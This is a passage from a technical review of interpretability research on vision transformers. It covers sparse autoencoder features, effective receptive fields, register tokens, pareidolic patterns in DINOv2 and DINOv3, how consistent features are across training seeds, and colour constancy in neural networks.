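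Their preferred method starts with the activation of one feature at one token and works backwards through the autoencoder and then the transformer. At each step, it divides the activation among that step's inputs according to how much each contributed, following the attention shares from token to token. This gives each image patch p a score, written A(p | z, I), where z is the feature activation and I is the image. The map of these scores is the effective receptive field. In the example above, nearly all of the floor's activation would go back to the pills. Each map describes one activation in one image, so the same feature can have a different effective receptive field in another image.

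In one image, a feature that Han and colleagues labelled "Despair" peaked on a patch of background floor, while the attribution highlighted spilled pills some distance away. They report that the feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature seemed to detect open mouths but also needed eyes and a nose, so they called it "roaring face".

A year later, the same group described more cases in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). In one, the patches where a layer 22 feature fired most strongly seemed to lie in arbitrary places. Its effective receptive fields covered three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. If "three" is the right label, the feature has a fairly steady meaning, even though a viewer can learn almost nothing from where it fires. Scattered activations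 are therefore weak evidence that a feature's meaning is unstable.

Attribution also helps interpret the extra token that represents the whole image, since that token doesn't correspond to any particular patch. One of its features got its activation from green regions throughout the image.

To find out how common such cases are, Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer. They flagged a feature if the patches where it fired most strongly did not match its effective receptive field. They found very few before layer 9, all of them features of the whole-image token. The count peaked in layer 22, at about 14 in 100.

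So even at the peak, most features fired roughly where their evidence was. The figure is uncertain because the researchers flagged features by eye, which they say is subjective, and because a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The first 100 features are also probably not typical, because the team used Matryoshka autoencoders. These train the lowest-numbered features to rebuild as much of the activation as possible without the others, which tends to make those features broader.

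### Testing the attributions on a blank canvas

Attribution scores depend on the method used to calculate them, so Han and colleagues compared methods with an insertion test. They started with a blank image and added patches of the original photograph one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. After each step they measured how much of the feature's original activation had returned. With a good ranking, the activation returns after only a few patches, which gives a larger area under the curve of activation against patches added.

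The baseline pasted in the patches in order of how strongly the feature fired on them. Ordering them by attribution recovered the activation faster across the layers, with a modest improvement even for features that fire where their evidence is. The attribution method that follows the attention shares did best of those tested.

The test supports the claim that the highlighted patches are enough to produce much of the activation, but it is weaker evidence about what happens in the original photograph. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures, and a few patches on a blank background are unlike any of them. The blank squares are also tokens, and the other tokens can use information from them. The test also starts with nothing and adds patches, so it gives little evidence about whether the feature would stay active if a patch were removed from the full image. The 2025 paper called its explanations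 causal, while Kim, Han and Kwak write more cautiously of "attributional evidence" and describe the insertion test as a proxy for whether the patches are sufficient.

A more direct test of the "Despair" feature would be to edit the original photograph into four versions, with both pills and a frown, only pills, only a frown, and neither, while leaving the rest of the scene intact. If the feature needs both, it should fire only on the version that has both.

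### Shifting the crop by one patch

Researchers can also study the influence of the surroundings by keeping a patch's pixels the same and changing what lies around it. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this on a large scale. They enlarged each image to be one patch wider and taller than the model's input, then took input-sized crops from the top left and bottom right corners. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the crops share a 13 by 13 block with identical pixels. If a feature depends only on what is in each patch, its activations over the shared block should match in both crops.

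To measure the difference, they used the earth mover's distance. One can think of an activation map as a pile of earth spread over the grid. The distance is the least work needed to turn the first pile into the second, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. The Contextual Dependency Score of feature j is

CDSⱼ = (1 / (k · D)) Σ EMD(N(M₁), N(M₂))

M₁ and M₂ are the feature's activation maps over the shared block in the two crops, and N divides a map by its total so that it sums to one. The sum runs over the k = 5 images that activate the feature most strongly. D is the diagonal of the shared block, (p − s)√2, for a model with p patches per side and a shift of s patches. Dividing by D makes results comparable across models with different grids.

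In one example, two crops share a block of 4 by 4 patches. The feature's activation is split equally between the first two patches of one row in the first crop, and between the last two in the second.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crop | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Second crop | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Each half has to move two patches, so the distance is ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. Dividing this by the diagonal, 4√2 (about 5.66), gives a score of about 0.35 for this image.

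Ro and colleagues computed the score for every feature in sparse autoencoders trained on the final layer of three CLIP encoders. In each encoder, most features formed a peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. They chose the threshold between low-scoring and high-scoring features by hand. Multiplying this threshold by the diagonal gives the average distance a feature's activation has to move for the feature to count as high-scoring.

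| Encoder | Shared block | Threshold | Threshold as a distance | High-scoring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 13 × 13 | 0.14 | 2.6 patches | 7,247 of 24,576 (29%) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 15 × 15 | 0.20 | 4.2 patches | 4,881 of 32,768 (15%) |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 23 × 23 | 0.13 | 4.2 patches | 10,445 of 32,768 (32%) |

These movements are large for a shift of a single patch. For a substantial minority of features in the last layer, where the feature fires depends on more than what is in the patch. Features split into two groups in a similar way in the base-sized versions of DINOv2 (trained on images alone), SigLIP2 (trained with captions) and DeiT3 (trained with category labels).

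### What the score can miss

Suppose the feature in the example fires on the same patches in both crops, with strength 8 in the first and 4 in the second. Dividing each map by its total makes the two maps identical, so the score is zero and the feature counts as independent of context, even though the change of surroundings halved its activation. Strength also matters to whether a feature has a fixed meaning, because later layers use it, and so does anyone who reads the feature with a threshold.

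Ro and colleagues point out that shifting the crop gives each shared patch a new position code as well as slightly different surroundings. A high score could come from either change.

Features that respond only to position are another problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues found features that fire on a particular row, column or patch of the grid whatever the picture shows. Such a feature stays at the same place in the crop, so it moves one patch across and one patch down relative to the picture, a distance of √2. Its score is therefore √2 / ((p − 1)√2) = 1/(p − 1), or about 0.08 for CLIP-B/16, well below the threshold of 0.14. This would put it in the low-scoring group, which Ro and colleagues interpret as carrying local information, even though it ignores the content of the patch.

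Finally, the surroundings change only slightly. On a 14-by-14 grid, each crop has only 27 patches that the other lacks, along two edges. A feature for dogs' ears might fire only if a dog's face is nearby. In most photographs the face would be in both crops, so the feature would score close to zero even though it depends on the face. So although a high score is fair evidence that something outside the patch affects where a feature fires, a low score doesn't establish that the feature uses only its own patch. The effective receptive field is a better guide to that, because it traces the evidence in the unshifted image.

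### Removing one group of features

Ro and colleagues also tested what the two groups contribute. They reconstructed the part of each patch token that comes from one group and subtracted it from the token. They then trained linear probes on the remainder for three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling every pixel of a scene by object type (segmentation, on ADE20K), and estimating how far away each pixel is (depth, on a collection of indoor scenes). Higher scores are better for the first two tasks, and lower error is better for depth.

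| Encoder | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.8841 |
| | high-scoring | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.8616 |
| | low-scoring | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.9481 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.8029 |
| | high-scoring | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.7994 |
| | low-scoring | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.8878 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.8063 |
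| | high-scoring | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.7894 |
| | low-scoring | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.8825 |

The clearest result is for segmentation. Removing the low-scoring features lowers the segmentation score by between 38% and 55%, while removing the high-scoring ones hardly changes it. This fits the view that low-scoring features describe what is at a given place. However, the comparison is somewhat uneven because the low-scoring group is at least twice as large as the high-scoring group in every encoder.

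ImageNet accuracy is harder to interpret. Removing the high-scoring features raised it in all three encoders, but in CLIP-L/14-336px, removing the low-scoring features raised it even more, by 2.2 percentage points. Removing features cannot add information about the image, so these gains must come from making the remaining information easier for a linear probe to use. The gains also mean that either group alone holds enough information to recognise most ImageNet categories in CLIP-L/14-336px. Ro and colleagues suggest that high-scoring features become more useful for classification as models get larger or take in finer images. Their tests on the other three families support the suggestion about model size, because removing the low-scoring features did less damage in larger models.

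The depth results are weaker evidence about context. The depth probe also received the unaltered whole-image token, so it could still use information about the whole scene.

### Tokens that stop describing their own patch

Many of the high-scoring features belong to tokens with a very high norm, which is the length of the token's vector. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described these tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, where they found a few among the patch tokens of large vision transformers. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. These outliers tended to appear in plain areas such as uniform background, on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

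Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what information the outliers contained. The probes identified a token's position on the grid 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the time from outliers, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from outliers. However, a single outlier was much more useful than a single ordinary token for identifying the subject of the whole image. On a collection of aircraft photographs, a probe identified the type of aircraft 17.1% of the time from one randomly chosen ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from one outlier. The token for a patch of empty sky can therefore contain little information about that patch and a lot about the aircraft.

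They proposed that the model reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. To give it another place to store this information, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The outliers disappeared, and DINOv2's patch tokens became more useful for finding objects without using labels. A standard method located an object correctly in 55.4% of images from one collection, up from 35.3%. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, got slightly worse at the same task.

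Two years later, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten units in the early layers. These units fired strongly at every outlier position and hardly anywhere else. When the researchers copied each unit's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the unit to zero everywhere else, the outlier moved to that patch. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart, or move them out of the image into an added, untrained token.

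This is much stronger causal evidence than an attribution map, because the researchers changed the activations and watched the outlier move. It also shows that the model needs the outlier somewhere, though not on any particular patch. When the researchers set the units to zero without moving the activation, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%.

Outliers overwrite local information, so Jiang and colleagues used them to defend CLIP against attacks in which someone writes a false label on an object to mislead the model. Placing outliers on the patches that contained the writing made the model 43% more robust to these attacks.

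Ro and colleagues measured how far attention from the whole-image token moved between the two shifted crops, separately for outliers and for other tokens. In CLIP-B/16 it moved 5.4 patches on average for outliers and 2.5 for other tokens, and the gap was wider in the other encoders. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because attention that falls on only a few tokens moves further when one of them drops out. In CLIP-B/16, high-scoring sparse autoencoder features also had a higher average total activation than low-scoring ones on outliers (83 against 10), but a lower one on other tokens (1.7 against 32).

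So a large part of the high-scoring group may be features that fire wherever the model stores its summary of the image. These features could still track a fixed property of the whole scene, such as the type of aircraft, even though they don't detect what is at the location where they fire.

### Where the register account falls short

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on more models and narrowed the original claims. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model but also found outliers in small models, whereas the original account had tied them to large ones. Patches that receive unusually high attention do not always have outlier norms. In vision transformers that progressively merge patches or restrict attention, the outliers can also hold different information. In one such model, PVT-b2, a probe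 predicted the position of outliers correctly every time, compared with 38% for other tokens, but the outliers were less useful for recognising the image. It is still not known why outliers form.

Adding registers to a vision transformer doesn't confine information to the patch it came from. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch token with the whole-image token and recorded whether the most similar patch lay on the main object. That patch was on the object in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for ResNet, a convolutional network.

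A masking test helps explain the low figure. When Shi and colleagues covered the patches most similar to the whole-image token, up to 70% of the picture, accuracy did not fall and sometimes rose slightly. Covering the least similar patches instead made it fall sharply. The pixels in the most similar patches were therefore of little use for recognising the object, so whatever their tokens shared with the whole-image token probably came from elsewhere in the picture.

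Shi and colleagues attribute the spread of object information to two causes acting together. Training with one label per image doesn't encourage the model to keep information about an object in that object's patches, and unrestricted attention lets it spread to others. They tested the second cause by confining attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer. This raised the share of images in which the most similar patch lay on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%, but it lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the mixing that makes patch tokens hard to interpret also contributes to the model's accuracy.

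### Patterns that appear without an image

Patch tokens can contain patterns that are not in the image. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave vision transformers images of white noise, in which every pixel is random and neighbouring patches are unrelated. In DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, the token values along a few feature directions formed smooth waves or grid-like patterns across the image, which should not happen if tokens reflect only the input. Lin and colleagues named the effect after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces and other meaningful shapes in random patterns.

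They took the keys from the last layer for eight different noise images and subtracted the average over patches from each set, which gave R₁ to R₈. Their index is the share of the response that recurs from one half of the images to the other:

κ = ⟨mean of R₁ to R₄, mean of R₅ to R₈⟩ / mean of ‖Rᵢ‖²

Here ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products, and ‖Rᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Rᵢ. An index of 1 means the keys are the same for every noise image, and 0 means nothing recurs. The index was 0.20 to 0.24 for the original DINO, 0.65 to 0.78 for DINOv2 and 0.95 to 0.96 for DINOv3. The noise is different each time, so the recurring part can only depend on a patch's position in the grid.

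The same directions account for much of the variation among tokens in real photographs. In the base-sized DINOv2, 8% of the directions accounted for 53% of the variance in the keys, and in DINOv3, 2% accounted for 65%. The keys of two patches can therefore be similar or different for reasons that have little to do with the objects in them, which affects methods that compare keys. When Lin and colleagues used DINOv3 with an object-finding method on 50 images of pure noise, the method selected the same region every time.

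Their next experiment shows that these directions interfere with finding objects. The researchers shrank the directions to the level of the others, using scales measured on a single noise image, and applied the same correction to every photograph. With the base-sized DINOv3, the method then found an object correctly in 68.1% of images in one collection, up from 42.5% and almost matching the original DINO. The keys therefore already contained the information about objects. Registers can't fix the problem, because DINOv3 already has them. The pattern also affects all the patch tokens, whereas outliers affect only a few.

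Lin and colleagues traced the pattern to the training objective. Unlike the original DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned partly by predicting the content of hidden patches from the visible ones. They trained two small transformers that differed only in whether their training included this task. Both developed the pattern in their middle layers, but it stayed strong to the last layer only in the one that predicted hidden patches.

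These measurements cover keys and final outputs, not sparse autoencoder features, which may or may not inherit the pattern. The pattern's effect also depends on how a researcher reads the tokens. Comparing keys directly gives every direction the same weight, so the pattern can dominate the result, but a trained probe can learn to ignore it. Linear probes on DINOv3 scored 51.7 for segmentation on ADE20K and 77.2% for ImageNet categories, both with and without the correction.

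## Do different analyses of one model find the same features?

Lin and colleagues' correction to DINOv3 showed that what a researcher finds in a model depends partly on the method. With sparse autoencoders, the researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary and how many features may fire at once, and a number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. If a second seed produces different features, the labels on the first set may describe the autoencoder as much as the vision model.

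### Why one model can yield several dictionaries

An SAE's objective rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction, but it has no term for finding the features that the model itself uses.

Suppose two properties, say redness and roundness, always occur together in a model's tokens. The model stores them along u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), with strengths a and b that each vary between 1 and 3, so the activation is h = (a, b). An SAE could learn u and v. It could also learn the directions p = (3, 1) and q = (1, 3), because

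h = ((3a − b)/8) p + ((3b − a)/8) q

and neither coefficient is ever negative in this range. Both dictionaries rebuild every token exactly with two active features. A TopK autoencoder with K = 2 has no reason to prefer either, and the seed may decide. The version that penalises total activation does have a preference, but for the wrong pair. With all directions scaled to length one, p and q need about 21% less total activation than u and v.

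According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together unless the researcher adds assumptions.

Training also has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the differences between seeds to these optima. The features also depend on dictionary size, since a larger dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones.

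### Measuring the overlap

Features in an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs has to begin with pairing their features. Researchers usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which matches each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other and makes the total similarity of the pairs as large as possible. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two features' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

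Paulo and Belrose studied only language models. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small model, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Even when they trained SAEs on Pythia with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

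Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it from the other seed had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured the average cosine similarity between matched features over four runs. Its results for DINOv2, with dictionaries of 2,000 features, include two kinds of SAE, an older method called convex non-negative matrix factorisation, and the method the paper proposes.

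| Method | Agreement between runs | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| SAE with a penalty on total activation | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

A value near 0.5 is an average, so it doesn't show how many features reappear with a new seed. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half do and the other half are new, but the average would be the same if every feature had only a roughly similar match. Paulo and Belrose did find two separate groups of features, one with close matches and one with distant matches, but they studied language models.

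### Tying features to real data

The archetypal SAE restricts where a feature's direction can lie. In an ordinary SAE it can point anywhere. In an archetypal one, it has to be a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ cⱼ, with every sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1

Using every activation as a cⱼ would take too much computation, so the team used 32,000 averages of similar activations, computed with k-means, a standard clustering method. The relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance from its weighted average.

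Archetypal SAEs raised agreement between runs to 0.927 with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that this figure is largely an artefact of how the runs were initialised. Every archetypal run started with the same k-means averages as its dictionary, so the dictionaries were identical before training, whereas each ordinary SAE started from a different random dictionary.

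To separate the two explanations, they also gave ordinary SAEs the k-means start, using DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits. They measured one minus the average cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement. Ordinary SAEs with random starts ended 0.433 apart, archetypal ones 0.243, and ordinary ones with the shared start 0.068. The SAEs therefore didn't need the constraint to agree, and the archetypal runs had drifted further from their common start than the ordinary runs with the same start.

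A better test is whether runs with different starts converge. On Pythia, archetypal dictionaries with random starts were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung did not repeat this test on a vision model. Their DINOv2 experiment covered only one class of image and one group of settings, but it still undermines the original comparison, because the shared start alone produced more agreement than the full method.

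Fel and colleagues also reported a result that the criticism doesn't affect. They made collages of four objects each, such as different gems, and trained SAEs on a vision model's activations for them, with as many features as there were kinds of object. For each kind of object, they scored how well the best single feature indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.81 and archetypal SAEs 0.95. The archetypal constraint may therefore help to find the right features even if it doesn't make separate runs converge on the same ones.

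### Sharing one dictionary across models

Features that recur in several vision models are less likely to be accidents of one analysis. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a single dictionary of 6,144 features on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. At each training step, they converted the activations of one randomly chosen model into a list of feature values. Three decoders, one for each model, then reconstructed the activations of all three models from that list. A feature lowers the total error most if it helps reconstruct every model's activations.

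More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, but on average only 27% of firings in DINOv2 coincided with firings on the same patches in both other models. Features that often fired together across the models also tended to contribute most to the reconstruction. Some features fired only in DINOv2, including several for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 38% of its features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5 for the ImageNet transformer, 26% for DINOv2, and 23% for SigLIP. They conclude that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But two separate SAEs trained with different seeds would also disagree, and without a measure of that disagreement, it is unclear how much of the gap joint training caused. The method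 also directly rewards shared features, so finding many of them is weaker evidence than finding the same features in independent analyses.

### Removing a feature and its match

Two features can point in the same direction but fire on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched features do to the model. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds on one layer and sampled 128 features from each. The Hungarian algorithm matched each sampled feature by direction with one feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs.

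For each pair, Li subtracted the first feature's contribution from every token in the layer, ran the later layers, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. He then did the same with the matched feature, starting again from the intact activations, to get δ′. The error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images that Li had kept out of training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but half as much has an error of exactly 0.25, so it just passes.

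| Encoder and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, or when he matched features with those of an SAE whose directions stayed random. The agreement is therefore far above chance, but it depends heavily on the setting. With 6,144 features instead of 3,072, only 41% of pairs passed at layer 11 of DINOv2. The low figure at layer 6 is hard to attribute to the layer itself, because the SAEs there had 552 features active on an average token, compared with 76 in the 3,072-feature SAEs at layer 11.

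Similar directions did not guarantee that two features would pass the test. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both reading and rebuilding failed. In most of these failures, the two features already differed in what they added at the edited layer. One pair agreed there but still had clearly different effects on the output, on images not used to select it.

If a second SAE had only split a feature into parts, adding the parts together should restore the original effect. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features, which raised the passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345. Splitting is therefore unlikely to explain most failures. Remixing remains possible, because in the example with redness and roundness, no weighting of the contributions along p and q equals the contribution along u, even though both dictionaries describe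 the same plane.

The test also compares only the features' effects, so it doesn't show whether matched features have the same meaning. Li tried to check whether they kept the same name, but could name fewer than one feature in ten using object outlines.

### DINOv2 seen through 32,000 features

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used an archetypal SAE to study DINOv2 in detail. Their dictionary has 32,000 features, about eight of which are active on each token, and reconstructs over 88% of the variance. To find which features matter for a task, they multiplied each feature's average activation by the weight that a linear probe for the task gives to its direction.

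The tasks relied on different features. For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important was an "Elsewhere" feature, which fired everywhere in the picture except on the object. It stopped firing when the researchers masked the object, so it was not simply detecting background. The 50 most important features for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects. Depth features fell into groups that responded to perspective lines, to shadows, and to changes in fine texture. Hundreds of features fired only on the register tokens, and those the team inspected seemed to track properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur.

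This account assumes that each feature is a direction, and that an activation is a sum of a few directions nearly at right angles. Several findings fit that assumption poorly. Many directions were more alike than random ones would be, and some formed opposite pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Three features, which encode position, fired throughout the dataset. Within one image, the tokens formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the team removed information about position.

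As an alternative, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It describes a token as a sum of several mixtures, each of which is a weighted average of landmark activations:

h = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with every sᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ sᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

One mixture might place the token near "rabbit" among animals, and another near "brown" among colours. Attention produces sums of such mixtures, because each head outputs a weighted average of values and the layer adds up the heads. If the hypothesis is right, a feature is a bounded region around a landmark. Pushing an activation further along one direction would first bring it closer to the landmark, then move it past the landmark into a region that real images never reach.

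In support, the team found that straight lines between two tokens soon leave the region that real tokens occupy, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay inside it. They also found that a method using only ten landmarks per image reconstructed tokens as well as an SAE. They call these results "compatible evidence, not proof", because other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

Some of the evidence against nearly orthogonal directions may be an artifact of the method. *Archetypal SAE* reports that archetypal dictionaries for DINOv2 scored 0.973 on a measure of overlap between directions, compared with 0.728 for TopK. Archetypal SAEs require each direction to be an average of real activations, which is likely to make the directions resemble one another. The findings about paths between tokens don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on a dictionary.

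### Features during training

The results so far come from finished models. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked features while a small 12-layer transformer trained for 300 passes over ImageNet. They saved the model repeatedly and trained an SAE on the whole-image token at each layer of each saved version.

To look for a feature in another layer or saved version of the model, they ranked test images by the feature's activation and correlated this ranking with two others. The first came from applying the same SAE to that layer or version, and the second from the best-matching feature of the SAE trained there. They kept the higher correlation. A feature "migrates" if the place where it is easiest to detect shifts by more than one layer during training.

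Features mostly migrated early on and towards earlier layers, moving by up to 2.5 layers on average in the most affected parts of the network. The share of features moving towards deeper layers never exceeded about 4%. Deeper layers settled sooner and more completely than shallow ones. The features also became more specific. Among the active features the team labelled, the share responding mainly to a single class rose from 8% after the first pass to 33% at the end.

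A feature label is therefore safest when it includes the layer and saved version of the model it came from. The size of the effect is less certain because Järve and colleagues trained each network and each SAE with only one seed. A feature could seem to vanish because the next SAE happened not to learn it. Reusing the old SAE guards against this only while the feature keeps roughly the same direction.

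### No definite features, or imperfect tools?

Paulo and Belrose take the instability as a sign that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features a model uses. Their strongest evidence is that larger dictionaries overlap less. If the model had a fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should have room for more of them and therefore overlap more. However, overlap rose with longer training, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unfinished optimisation.

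The collage experiment also suggests that the instability comes from the tools. The researchers knew which objects they had put in the collages, and ordinary SAEs recovered them less well than archetypal SAEs did. An unstable dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model has no definite features, although an object in a picture need not correspond to a single direction in the model.

SAEs find more than noise. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the classes that activate a DINOv2 feature fill a complete group in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Across all layers, 479 SAE features, about one in a thousand, did so almost perfectly. Only 6 random directions did, out of as many as there were SAE features in total, and none of the model's own units did. The result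 doesn't show whether an SAE trained with another seed would find the same features.

A model could also have definite structure without having definite single features. Li cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that subspaces recur across seeds but single features do not. In the example with redness and roundness, the plane would be a property of the model, while the axes would depend on the SAE. Unstable directions would also be unsurprising under the Minkowski hypothesis, because the model's definite structure would consist of landmarks and regions.

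The features that passed Li's test with every other seed are the best candidates for features that belong to the model, since a random start is unlikely to produce the same effect five times. But all five SAEs were trained with the same objective, which penalises total activation. In the earlier example, that penalty would favour p and q over u and v whatever the seed, so separate runs could find nearly the same directions even if the model does not use them.

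## Do features separate a surface from the light falling on it?

When separately trained autoencoders find the same feature, that is evidence that the feature belongs to the model, but it doesn't show what the feature tracks in the world. For surface properties, researchers can test this more directly by keeping the surface the same, changing the light, and checking whether the model's output changes. Nobody has measured the reflectance of the objects in ordinary photographs, so most of these studies use computer graphics, where researchers choose the reflectance, shapes and lighting.

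### Naming paint under changing light

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, rendered images of a plain room with one object floating in it. The object had one of 2,115 shapes and was painted to match one of 1,600 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples ordered by hue, lightness and colourfulness. Six patches on the back wall had the same paint in every image. One of 279 natural lights, most of them measured in forests, lit the room. The network had to identify the chip that matched the object's paint.

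The team trained two versions of the same small convolutional network, DeepCC on images under all the training lights and Deep65 on images under a single standard daylight. On new images of the kind each had trained on, DeepCC identified the exact chip 76% of the time and Deep65 86%, compared with 0.06% for guessing. Under four new lights, DeepCC's median accuracy across chips was 80%, and Deep65's was zero.

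In Deep65's training images, a given paint always sent much the same light to the camera, so training did not require the network to distinguish the paint from the light it reflected. Its outputs appeared to have a fixed meaning only because one part of the context, the lighting, hardly varied.

To measure how well a network discounts the light, Flachot and colleagues used a constancy index:

index = 1 − (distance from the correct chip to the chosen chip) / (shift caused by the light)

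The score is based on distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people. If a light shifts a chip's colour by 10 units, a network that still names the right chip scores 1. A network that ignores the light names the chip that normally has the shifted colour, so it is wrong by 10 units and scores 0. An error of 20 units scores −1. DeepCC scored above 0.83 on three quarters of the images, which is at the high end of what people achieve in similar experiments. Deep65 mostly scored below zero, so its errors were usually larger than the colour shift caused by the light.

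DeepCC's constancy also depended on the light. The training lights varied mainly between yellow and blue, as natural daylight does. The constancy index averaged 0.96 under the new yellow light but 0.82 under the red one, which was outside the training range.

### Taking away the clues to the light

Flachot and colleagues then changed the room while leaving the paint on the object as it was.

| Room around the object | Median accuracy of DeepCC | Median constancy index |
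|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 1.0 |
| Coloured patches removed | 40% | 0.62 |
| Room lit by a different light from the object | 0% | −1.32 |
| No room, only black | 0% | −3.9 |

The third test used objects cut from a scene rendered under one light and pasted into a room rendered under another. DeepCC identifies the paint correctly from pixels like these when the room's light matches, so the errors came from the surroundings. The error tended to grow with the difference between the two lights (correlation 0.59). DeepCC's output is therefore a context-dependent readout in a strong sense, because the same object pixels lead to different outputs about the paint in different rooms. The network fails here for the same reason that dividing by a neighbour's brightness fails when a shadow edge falls between two surfaces.

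The result with the black background is weaker evidence. DeepCC was never trained on images of an object without a room, and an index of −3.9 means that its errors were far larger than if it had only failed to discount the light. The unfamiliar image probably caused some of the drop in performance.

DeepCC also did more than estimate a single light for the whole image. A standard method, the von Kries correction, divides each colour channel of the image by the strength of the light in that channel. Even when given the true light, this method left a median error of 2.9 units, whereas DeepCC's median error was zero. One correction for the whole image cannot account for light that bounces off the walls onto the object. DeepCC must have used other information in the scene, such as the object's position.

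Ten copies of DeepCC trained from different random starts did not all rely on the same clues. Hiding the red patch on the wall lowered one copy's accuracy by 22 percentage points and another's by only 2.3. Larger networks, including ResNet-50, hardly relied on the patches, but they too failed when the light on the object did not match the light in the room.

### Different codes for the same colours

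Flachot and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of DeepCC's five layers to find where constancy arises. The constancy index rose steadily from the first layer to the last, so no single layer separates the surface from the light. The wall patches made a significant difference only from the third layer on.

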